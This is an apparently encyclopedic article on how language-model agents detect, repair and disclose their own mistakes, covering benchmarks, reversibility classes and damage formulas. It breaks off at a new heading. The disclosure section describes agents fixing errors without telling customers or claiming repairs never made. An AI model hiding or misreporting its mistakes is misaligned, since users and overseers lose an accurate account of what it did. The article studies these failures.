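# Self-correction and error recovery by language-model agents after mistaken actions

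## Mistaken actions, recovery and lasting damage

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as running commands, editing files, changing customer records or sending messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Some of these actions are wrong. A person can ignore a wrong answer in a chat, but a wrong change to an account remains until someone reverses it. Research on self-correction and error recovery examines whether the agent detects, repairs and reports its mistakes, and what is still broken when it stops.

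### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Other agents use the same basic cycle. A surrounding program, often called a harness, combines the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. A run is one attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of actions and observations.

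The model knows about its earlier actions only from what the prompt contains, and the prompt grows with every call. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that fit into a single query, counting both the input and the reply. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request and fill the window. Codex handles this by compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length. An early version used a summary that the model wrote, while later versions use a compressed item that people cannot read.

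Compaction makes it harder for an agent to find an old mistake. Suppose the agent read a customer's record early in the run and then changed it incorrectly. After compaction, the original values may remain only as a phrase in a summary, or not at all. The agent can read the record again, but it will see the current contents, including the mistake.

### A mistake that reports success

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a phone company in which an agent handles customer service and a second language model plays the customer. One customer has three lines, and two of the phone numbers differ only in the last digit. Under company policy, when a customer is outside their home network, the agent should check whether the line allows roaming, which lets a phone use other companies' networks, and switch it on at no charge if it does not.

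Suppose a customer calls from abroad because one phone has no mobile data, and the agent enables roaming on the wrong line. The tool makes the change and returns a success message because the customer and line identifiers it requires are both valid. This example comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark built from mistakes that agents made in their own attempts at tasks.

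This is a silent error, meaning that nothing in the tool's reply indicates that anything went wrong. A mistyped identifier for a line that does not exist would have put an error message into the prompt that the model could react to. Here the software did exactly what the call specified, so only comparing the call with the customer's request can reveal the problem.

Whether an action is a mistake depends on the request, the rules and the information the agent had at the time. For example, an agent that changes the wrong phone line because the customer read out the wrong number has not made a mistake, though the same action would be one if the customer had given the right number. A departure from the expected solution isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a task may have several acceptable solutions.

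### What recovery involves

The agent first has to notice its mistake. The customer's phone is still offline, but that is weak evidence. Tasks in this simulated company combine two to nine separate faults, such as airplane mode or a badly seated SIM card, so a competent agent should expect the phone to stay offline after one fix. The run's history has better evidence, because the agent can compare the phone number the customer gave with the identifier in its own call. Researchers credit an agent with error awareness when it states that something has gone wrong or makes a fix aimed at the problem.

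After noticing that something is wrong, an agent must still work out which earlier action caused it, a step known as localization. For example, an agent that wrongly blames a customer's handset will tell the customer to restart it and leave its own mistake with the phone line uncorrected.

Correction means reversing the specific unwanted effect, here by switching roaming off again on the line where the agent enabled it by mistake. This step is easy to skip, because the agent may find the right line, enable roaming there, see the phone connect and never go back to the first line. The customer is then satisfied even though the first line is still wrong. The agent also needs to know the old setting. If the first line already had roaming, switching it off would be a second mistake, and an agent that did not read the record before changing it cannot tell.

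A careful agent then checks the repair by reading the record again. The check is worth repeating near the end of the run, because a later action can undo the repair, for instance when the agent resumes troubleshooting and enables the wrong line again.

Disclosure, or telling the customer about the mistake, matters because the customer cannot see the company's database. Someone else may carry the phone on the other line and may have used it in the meantime. The agent can tell the customer first and ask permission to correct the mistake, or correct it and report it afterwards. It may also fix the line without telling the customer, admit the error without fixing it, or claim a repair that it never made.

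The agent should then finish the original request if it can. Sometimes it cannot, and sometimes the mistake itself cannot be fixed. In the retail part of the same benchmark, for example, an agent may modify the items in a pending order only once, and after that it can neither modify the order again nor cancel it. An agent that submits the wrong shirt size therefore cannot correct the order before delivery. Further attempts can only waste time or make things worse, so the agent should stop, say what happened and hand the customer to a human. A fair evaluation has to allow for that outcome.

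### Transient errors and lasting damage

If the agent turns roaming back off on the wrong line before the conversation ends, and nobody has used it in the meantime, the mistake was a transient error because its effects are gone by the end of the run. If the line is still changed, the agent has left lasting damage. Damage counts as lasting if the unwanted change outlives the run, even if a clerk can fix it in ten seconds the next morning. Someone still has to find the change first, and after a silent error nobody has been alerted to look for it.

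Comparing the state before and after a run does not always distinguish recovery from lasting damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested undo procedures on files and databases that someone else had changed after the agent did. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased the other person's later work. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that another user had since added. A before-and-after comparison would have missed this loss because the database looked exactly as it had at the start.

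### Which actions can be undone

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) sort the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026), is reversible because unticking it leaves no trace. A mistaken charge to a customer's card is compensatable. A refund returns the money but does not erase the charge, and in the simulated shop of Barres and colleagues it takes five to seven business days to reach a card, leaving the customer out of pocket in the meantime. An urgent page that wakes an engineer at three in the morning is irreversible because the agent can apologize but cannot undo the interrupted sleep.

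*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives these classes a compact formal statement. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out the action and then its inverse amounts to having done nothing. An action is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some follow-up leaves the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensating is prohibitive.

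"Acceptable" and "prohibitive" are judgments, and papers sometimes differ on them. Sah and colleagues count a wire transfer as compensatable, but *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, lists executed payments and external mail among the operations that cannot be reversed at all. The disagreement is mostly about what undoing means. Engineers have long accepted the weaker sense, which is offsetting an action's effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this kind of compensation to "sagas" in database design, where a long transaction is split into small ones, each with its own offsetting operation.

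Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter test for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already be authorized to restore it without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The roaming mistake passes this test if the agent knows the old setting, has a tool to restore it, and does so before anyone uses the line. The class of an action therefore depends partly on circumstances and can change within minutes.

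Recovery can also depend on preparation. Once a command to delete a database has run, nothing is left from which to rebuild it, even if the agent correctly diagnoses its mistake. The design in *CoAgent* therefore has each tool save whatever will be needed to undo its action before it acts. For a deletion, that means a copy of the database's structure and contents.

A harness can always rewind an agent by cutting its prompt back to an earlier point, as *Revisable by Design* notes, but this does not undo the agent's changes to the outside world, which can be rolled back only in part. Rewinding can also cause new errors, because an agent restarted from before a payment has no record of it and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, lists duplicated side effects of this kind among the known failures. Only 27 of the 435 works coded in the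 survey offered any rollback mechanism.

### Why task success hides the damage

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed. In the phone-company tasks, the success test is a set of checks on the final state, such as whether the customer's service is connected. An agent that enables roaming on the wrong line and then on the right one can pass every check while leaving the first line changed, and its run scores the same as one with no mistake. Dokme and colleagues found more serious damage among runs that had passed their tests, including some that left a duplicate payment in place.

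The score can also mislead in the opposite direction. Sah and colleagues describe an agent that renews a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sees only a timeout. Unlike in the roaming case, the action worked but appears to have failed. An agent that tries again charges the customer twice, yet a test that inspects only the final answer may pass it. An agent that stops because it cannot tell whether the first charge went through does the customer no harm but may fail the same test, in which case a developer choosing by score would pick the agent that double-charges.

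### Kinds of evidence

Researchers looking for better measures have used several designs, which count different things. In some studies, a model looks for errors in text it has just written, with no external environment to damage. Others examine records of ordinary runs, which show natural errors in their usual proportions, but agents are hard to compare because each faces its own mistakes. To make the comparison fair, some experimenters save the history and environment just after a mistake, as a checkpoint, and resume different agents from it. Injecting failures, such as the dropped confirmation, lets experimenters control the timing, but these failures often produce obvious signs that an agent's own mistakes do not. Other tests put agents in situations where a destructive action is tempting and record whether they avoid it, revert it or report it. Trials of recovery training and undo tools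 measure whether these interventions help. Incident reports from real use show how lasting damage affects people, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate because nobody counts the runs in which an agent made the same mistake and corrected it.

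## How recovery changes the count of lasting damage

An agent can leave less damage by making fewer mistakes or by undoing more of them. Most studies measure only one of these, but a user needs both to work out how much damage will remain when the agent stops.

### The basic formula

Suppose an agent takes *n* actions and each has a probability *e* of being a mistake. On average it makes *n·e* mistakes. A share *i* of them is irreversible, so *n·e·i* mistakes become lasting damage whatever the agent does next. The agent could in principle undo the other *n·e·(1 − i)*. If it undoes a share *r* of these, the recovery rate, then *n·e·(1 − i)(1 − r)* remain. Adding the two groups gives *D*, the expected number of lasting errors:

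*D* = *n·e*·[*i* + (1 − *i*)(1 − *r*)]

The bracket is the chance that any one mistake lasts, and it simplifies to 1 − (1 − *i*)*r*.

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B each take 100 actions, and 10% of their mistakes are irreversible. A errs in 4% of its actions and recovers from 45% of its reversible mistakes, while B errs in 2% and recovers from 65%. A makes 4 mistakes and leaves 4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55) = 2.38 of them in place. B makes 2 and leaves 2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.83, so it makes half as many mistakes as A but leaves about a third as much lasting damage. If B recovered at A's rate, it would leave 1.19.

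Perfect recovery would still leave 0.4 lasting errors for A and 0.2 for B, because some mistakes are irreversible. Those numbers would fall only if the agents made fewer mistakes or if fewer of their mistakes were irreversible.

The 10% is a guess, and real data constrain it poorly. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, classed 0.8% of the actions in a sample of about 998,000 tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. That share covers all actions, and mistakes may be more or less reversible than the rest. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75% of the 65 unsafe actions found in 2,518 agent runs were irreversible, but the researchers had selected those actions for being dangerous.

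The number of actions matters as much as the error rate. If B takes five times as many actions, it leaves 4.15 lasting errors, more than A leaves in its 100 actions. B's total reaches A's at about 290 actions. People seem to be giving agents longer jobs. Anthropic reported that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

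### Damage from repair attempts

The formula assumes that a failed repair leaves things no worse than before. To drop that assumption, let *a* be the number of repair attempts per action and *h* the average number of new lasting errors per attempt:

*D* = *n·e*·[*i* + (1 − *i*)(1 − *r*)] + *n·a·h*

If agent A makes three repair attempts in its 100 actions, and one attempt in ten causes a new lasting error, its total number of lasting errors rises from 2.38 to 2.68.

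The count *a* has to include repairs of things that were never broken, such as a second payment made after the first had gone through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, LIMBO, in which frontier models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56–74% of episodes. LIMBO is designed to provoke this error, so *h* should be much lower in ordinary work. Still, an agent that tries to fix everything that looks wrong can raise both its recovery rate and the total damage it causes.

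Recovery can also lower *e*, which the formula treats as fixed. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may be because errors cluster in the hard parts of a task. But an agent that builds on a false belief or a corrupted file will also make mistakes it would otherwise have avoided, so an early repair prevents several later errors.

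The formula still holds when errors cluster, since averages add up whether or not errors are independent, but clustering changes how the damage is spread across runs. If errors were independent, about 9% of A's 100-action runs and 43% of B's would end with no lasting damage. If the same number of errors came in bursts, more runs would end with no lasting damage, and the damaged runs would be worse.

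### Why a recovery rate can mislead

A recovery rate depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as on how well it repairs them. In a second invented example, two agents do the same work and are equally good at repair, each fixing 90% of its easy mistakes and 10% of its hard ones. The stronger agent makes far fewer easy mistakes.

| | Easy mistakes | Hard mistakes | Repaired | Left in place | Recovery rate |
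|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 77% |
| Stronger agent | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 37% |

The stronger agent's recovery rate is less than half the weaker agent's, but it leaves less damage. Its rate is low because it avoids the mistakes that are easy to fix.

Real data from chat models solving maths problems show a similar pattern. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave 500 problems to each of three models and asked them to check the answers they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), and GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed 45 of its 168 (27%). DeepSeek-Chat fixed a smaller share of its errors but had only 25 wrong answers left, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, the difference in rates could be chance, but the difference in remaining wrong answers could not. Li tested this kind of correction only on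 wrong answers, so neither total includes right answers that the models would have changed to wrong ones when checking them.

One partial remedy is to compare agents on tasks where all of them erred, as *When to Intervene?* (2026) does for desktop agents. Two agents can still make different mistakes on the same task, but resuming both from the same checkpoint removes that difference.

### Per error, per task or per action

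Researchers can count lasting damage per mistake, per action or per task, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that agent A from the earlier example gets tasks that need 20 actions each, while agent B, being more capable, gets tasks that need 100. B leaves fewer lasting errors than A per mistake (0.42 versus 0.60) and per action (0.008 versus 0.024), but more per task (0.83 versus 0.48).

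Lasting damage per mistake is the right measure for studying repair itself, although experiments with injected failures often count only the runs in which the fault occurred. Damage per action accounts for differences in workload, but an agent can lower it by adding harmless steps, such as reading the same file twice. Damage per task matters most to someone who delegates whole jobs, but it is a fair way to compare two agents only if their tasks are alike.

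### The ERR measure

The arithmetic so far takes the recovery rate as given. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, tried to predict how well an agent recovers from a simpler statistic. They charge the agent a loss at every step *t*:

*ℓ*ₜ = (1 if the step ends in an unresolved tool failure, otherwise 0) + *λ* × (tokens used in the step ÷ the most used in any step)

The weight *λ* is 0.5. The loss for a whole run is the sum of each step's loss multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, with *γ* = 0.9, so later steps count for less. Expected Recovery Regret (ERR) is the agent's average loss minus the average loss of the best possible way of recovering from the same faults. Nobody knows the best possible way, so the experiments use the best method tested instead.

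The simpler statistic is the Efficiency Score:

ES = RR ÷ (1 + *λC*)

RR is the share of runs that succeed, and *C* is a run's token use on a scale from 0 to 1. The claimed law is ERR ≈ (1 − ES) ÷ (1 − *γ*), or 10 × (1 − ES) when *γ* is 0.9.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested the law on four open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Thinking V1 32B, using benchmarks with faults such as malformed replies and changed data formats. They compared five setups, and the predicted regret was within 5% of the observed value in each. An agent with no recovery method had an ES of 0.312, a predicted regret of 6.88 and an observed regret of 7.17. Their own method, FORTIFY, had an ES of 0.814, a predicted regret of 1.86 and an observed regret of 1.87.

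This relationship may not be a law. Regret is calculated by subtracting the loss of the best method tested, so that method should have a regret of zero, but the lowest regret reported is 1.87. Either the published results omit a better method, or the calculation differed from the description. The theory also gives no reason to expect a slope of exactly 10. In the derivation, regret rises in proportion to 1 − ES, but there is an unknown constant that Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the scale without estimating it. They acknowledge that some of the close fit could come from measuring every method against the same reference, and that they have not tested the frontier models used in deployed agents.

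Even if the law held, ERR could not replace *r* in the damage formula. Its "recovery rate" RR is the success rate of whole runs, so a run with no mistakes counts the same as one in which the agent repaired ten. Token use also has a large effect on the predicted regret. For FORTIFY, which succeeded in 94.7% of runs, the law would predict a regret of 0.53 instead of 1.86 if token use were not counted. Because of the discounting, a failure at step 20 counts for only 12% as much as one at the start, although a deleted file is an equal loss whenever the agent deletes it. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu themselves say that the law cannot describe how effects accumulate once recovery makes persistent changes.

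### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of why agents fail at long tasks. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. Ord noticed that the results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

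*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the task length and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

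Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The second inference is weak, because an agent can have a constant failure rate whether it never recovers or always recovers from the same share of its mistakes. If every mistake ends the task unless the agent repairs it at once, and the chance of repair stays the same throughout, recovery multiplies the failure rate by 1 − (1 − *i*)*r* and the rate remains constant. For agent A in the first example, the rate falls from 4% to 2.38% per action, which lengthens the half-life from 17 actions to 29. For agent B, the half-life rises from 34 actions to 83.

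Repairs usually take a while, and Wang and colleagues describe a model that allows for this. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In their illustrative numbers, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The recovery rate in the earlier sense is then five errors in six, because a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at each step. Over a long run the failure rate again settles at a constant level, about 0.46% per step, compared with 3% without recovery.

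Recovery changes the shape of the curve of success against task length only if the chance of recovering changes as the run goes on. In METR's data, people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the curve might mix people of different ability. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis for agents as well, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate is constant if an extra parameter, *k*, is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

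Mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the average failure rate fall over the course of a run, even if agents get no better at recovering. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of failing at each step on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the surviving runs is about 1.5%, although the rate for each task has stayed the same. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises within each task.

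Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, which help to separate task difficulty from bad luck, and found no evidence that the rate declines. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the estimates suggested that the rate rises. This interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. The assumption failed when Zhao tested it on chains of arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect. These were not agent tasks, so the result may not apply to METR's tasks.

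Studies that score individual steps avoid some of these difficulties. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This is consistent with unrepaired errors causing further ones, though later parts of a task may also be harder. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to correlation between errors. But correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, because the same number of errors would be concentrated in fewer runs. For reliability to fall faster, the error rate must rise with the length of the task.

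This kind of survival curve records only failed tasks. If an agent leaves a roaming mistake uncorrected but still completes the task, *D* rises by one and the curve doesn't change.

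## Experiments on models finding errors in their own output

The recovery rate *r* depends first on whether the agent notices its mistake, and experiments on text test this step separately. Researchers have a model write an answer, or give it one that contains an error, and record whether it finds the error.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without outside feedback by having a model answer a question, criticize its answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after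 one round. The gains in some earlier papers came from using the answer key to end the review as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%.

The decline is partly due to GPT-4's high starting accuracy. It began with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so a review that made 5% of the right answers wrong would do more harm than fixing every wrong answer could offset. This is the text equivalent of an agent causing damage while trying to repair a mistake, and it is worst for models that are usually right.

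Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured finding errors and fixing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, with the first wrong step, if any, marked. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically and drops one halfway through. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) only 52.9% of the time.

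To test error correction, the researchers cut PaLM 2's solutions off just before the first wrong step and had the model write a different step and continue. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when the restart point was random. On the other four tasks, it corrected between 18% and 37%, again better than a random restart. Knowing the location clearly helps, but the paper's title overstates the benefit, since most wrong answers stayed wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. These models' main weakness was failing to notice errors as they wrote, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when given the error's location.

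### What reasoning models changed

Newer "reasoning" models learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table gives the percentage of solutions in which each model located the first mistake.

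| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, standard | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in order | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, averages 84%, against 40% for GPT-4 (whose 52.9% came from a different prompting method). The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so comparing them shows more clearly what reasoning adds. Reasoning made almost no difference on arithmetic but a very large difference on sorting words.

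Von Recum and colleagues also inserted faults, such as a false mathematical fact or a wrong step, into correct reasoning by nine open-weight models, and let each model continue from there eight times. In most settings and for nearly every problem, a majority of the continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models were more robust, and early faults did more harm. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt, such as "wait". Paraphrasing the reasoning, which was meant to preserve its content, removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. The test favoured recovery because it used only problems that every model had already solved and put a single fault into otherwise sound work.

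Unwarranted doubt is also a problem. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22–35% of self-corrections in the reasoning models it examined began without explicit evidence of an error, and many of these were attempts to correct reasoning that was already right. But a model that corrects itself only when it has such evidence will miss errors that produce none.

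Reasoning may help less when a task has no single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight frontier models to write scientific test items under a set of rules, then criticize and revise them. First attempts contained about one valid item on average, revision helped only modestly, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

### The self-correction blind spot

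A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell these apart. A chat prompt labels each message with a role, such as user, model or tool. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

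blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 1.9% when the error was its own. This relative drop of 97% is called the model's blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and reasoning models had little or none. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Every test item contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would lead models to abandon right answers.

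Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. A model may not know enough to recognize its own mistakes. The 64.5% therefore measures how much the role label matters for errors a model is able to correct, and is weak evidence of how many of its everyday errors it would catch.

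*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. Other conditions also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or a note in the system's memory. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when a memory note repeated it. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 problems. One exception was gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that already rejected 76.7% of the claims.

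Repeating the claim changes its label and also shows the model which claim to look at. Chen and colleagues tested this second effect on Qwen2.5-72B by setting the claim apart without giving it a new role, which alone produced part of the gain. Some of the apparent blind spot is therefore the familiar difficulty of locating the mistake.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao et al., 2026) introduced ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 tool-use dialogues covering 88 tools, with errors inserted into both the user's and the assistant's turns. The 12 models tested reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. Their performance dropped sharply when they had to find and repair their own earlier mistakes instead of criticizing someone else's dialogue.

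### How past errors lead to new ones

An unnoticed error can also make the next one more likely. Rahman and colleagues saw this in agents' runs, but errors may cluster there because some parts of a task are harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a task whose steps are all equally hard. The prompt contains a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. The experimenters rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong.

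The more errors researchers inserted into the models' earlier answers, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history but less accurate when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. This doesn't measure self-correction, because a model could score perfectly while carrying an old error to the end. When they told models to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns from the prompt helped, but only because the latest total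 contains all the information needed for the task.

### Diagnosing failed runs

Agents' runs are usually longer and messier than these exercises. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,821 recorded runs from six simulated tasks, including text adventures, household chores and web shopping, and tested whether GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B could detect a failure in a run, find the steps where it happened and explain its cause. Both models detected failures in about 94% of runs, but the researchers had selected runs that contained failures, so a model that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. On group travel planning, where the errors were subtler, detection fell to 60% for Qwen3-32B and 66% for GPT-4.1.

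Both models got all three parts right in fewer than 30% of runs. On average, the steps GPT-4.1 picked overlapped with the marked steps by 57%, and Qwen3-32B's by 46%. The models failed most often at explaining the cause.

In a second test, agents reviewed a failed run and then faced a situation where they could make a similar mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, they avoided a repeat 48.5% of the time if the model had diagnosed the first failure correctly in all three parts, and 37.3% otherwise. When it had found the right steps but misidentified the cause, the published figures imply that they avoided a repeat only about 21% of the time. The wrong diagnosis may not have caused the repeats, since some failures may be both harder to explain and harder to avoid. Still, knowing where the mistake was seems to have helped less here than in BIG-Bench Mistake, where the model only had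 to rewrite one step. The recorded runs also came from a mixture of agents, so GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were mostly diagnosing other agents' mistakes.

### Why models miss their own errors

One explanation is that training text rarely shows a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data used to train chat models. The typical example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning-model output. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections, almost none of them about maths. The blind spot shrank by 76%, and accuracy on maths problems with an error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because changing the training data changed the behaviour. The same may be true of tool use. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language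 Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to reflect on its errors corrected 58.9% of them, against 9.1% for an earlier model, ToolLLM. The training also included a second technique, so reflection may not explain the whole difference.

Another possibility is that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. They learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. The running-total experiment supports this, especially since making the model larger did not remove the effect. Tsui also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguishes an error in the model's own reply from the same error in a user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the "user" side raised its accuracy on maths problems from 1.9% to at most 31.4%, well short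 of 65.2%. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it must work another way.

A model may also need information from outside. If it made a mistake because it relied on false information, it will probably approve the mistake when it checks. Tsui's results on natural errors and the improvement from an answer key in the 2023 experiments fit this explanation best. But the model has to act on the information. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that could use a tool to check whether the links they cited worked. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links and GPT-5-nano with 7.5%, because GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

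All three explanations could be true of different errors. Training and consistency can explain why a model fails to correct an error it can detect. They matter less for natural errors if models leave most of those uncorrected even when someone else appears to have made them, as Tsui's small models did.

### From text to actions

Agents get more outside information than most models in these experiments. A failed command returns an error message, and the agent may be more likely to respond to it because it appears under the tool's role instead of the model's own. When an error is silent, the tool reports success, which may make the agent less likely to correct the mistake.

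Repair is also much easier in text, where a model can reach the right answer without correcting the wrong one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested R1 reasoning models on maths problems with an error planted in their reasoning. The models gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in 55–78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. This is harmless in a maths problem, but an agent that left a mistaken change to a customer's account in place would cause lasting damage.

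## Observation of agents' ordinary runs

Recordings of agents' ordinary work show which mistakes they made and what they did next. But the errors are not labeled, so someone has to decide what counts as an error and whether the agent recovered from it.

### How ReInBench labels errors

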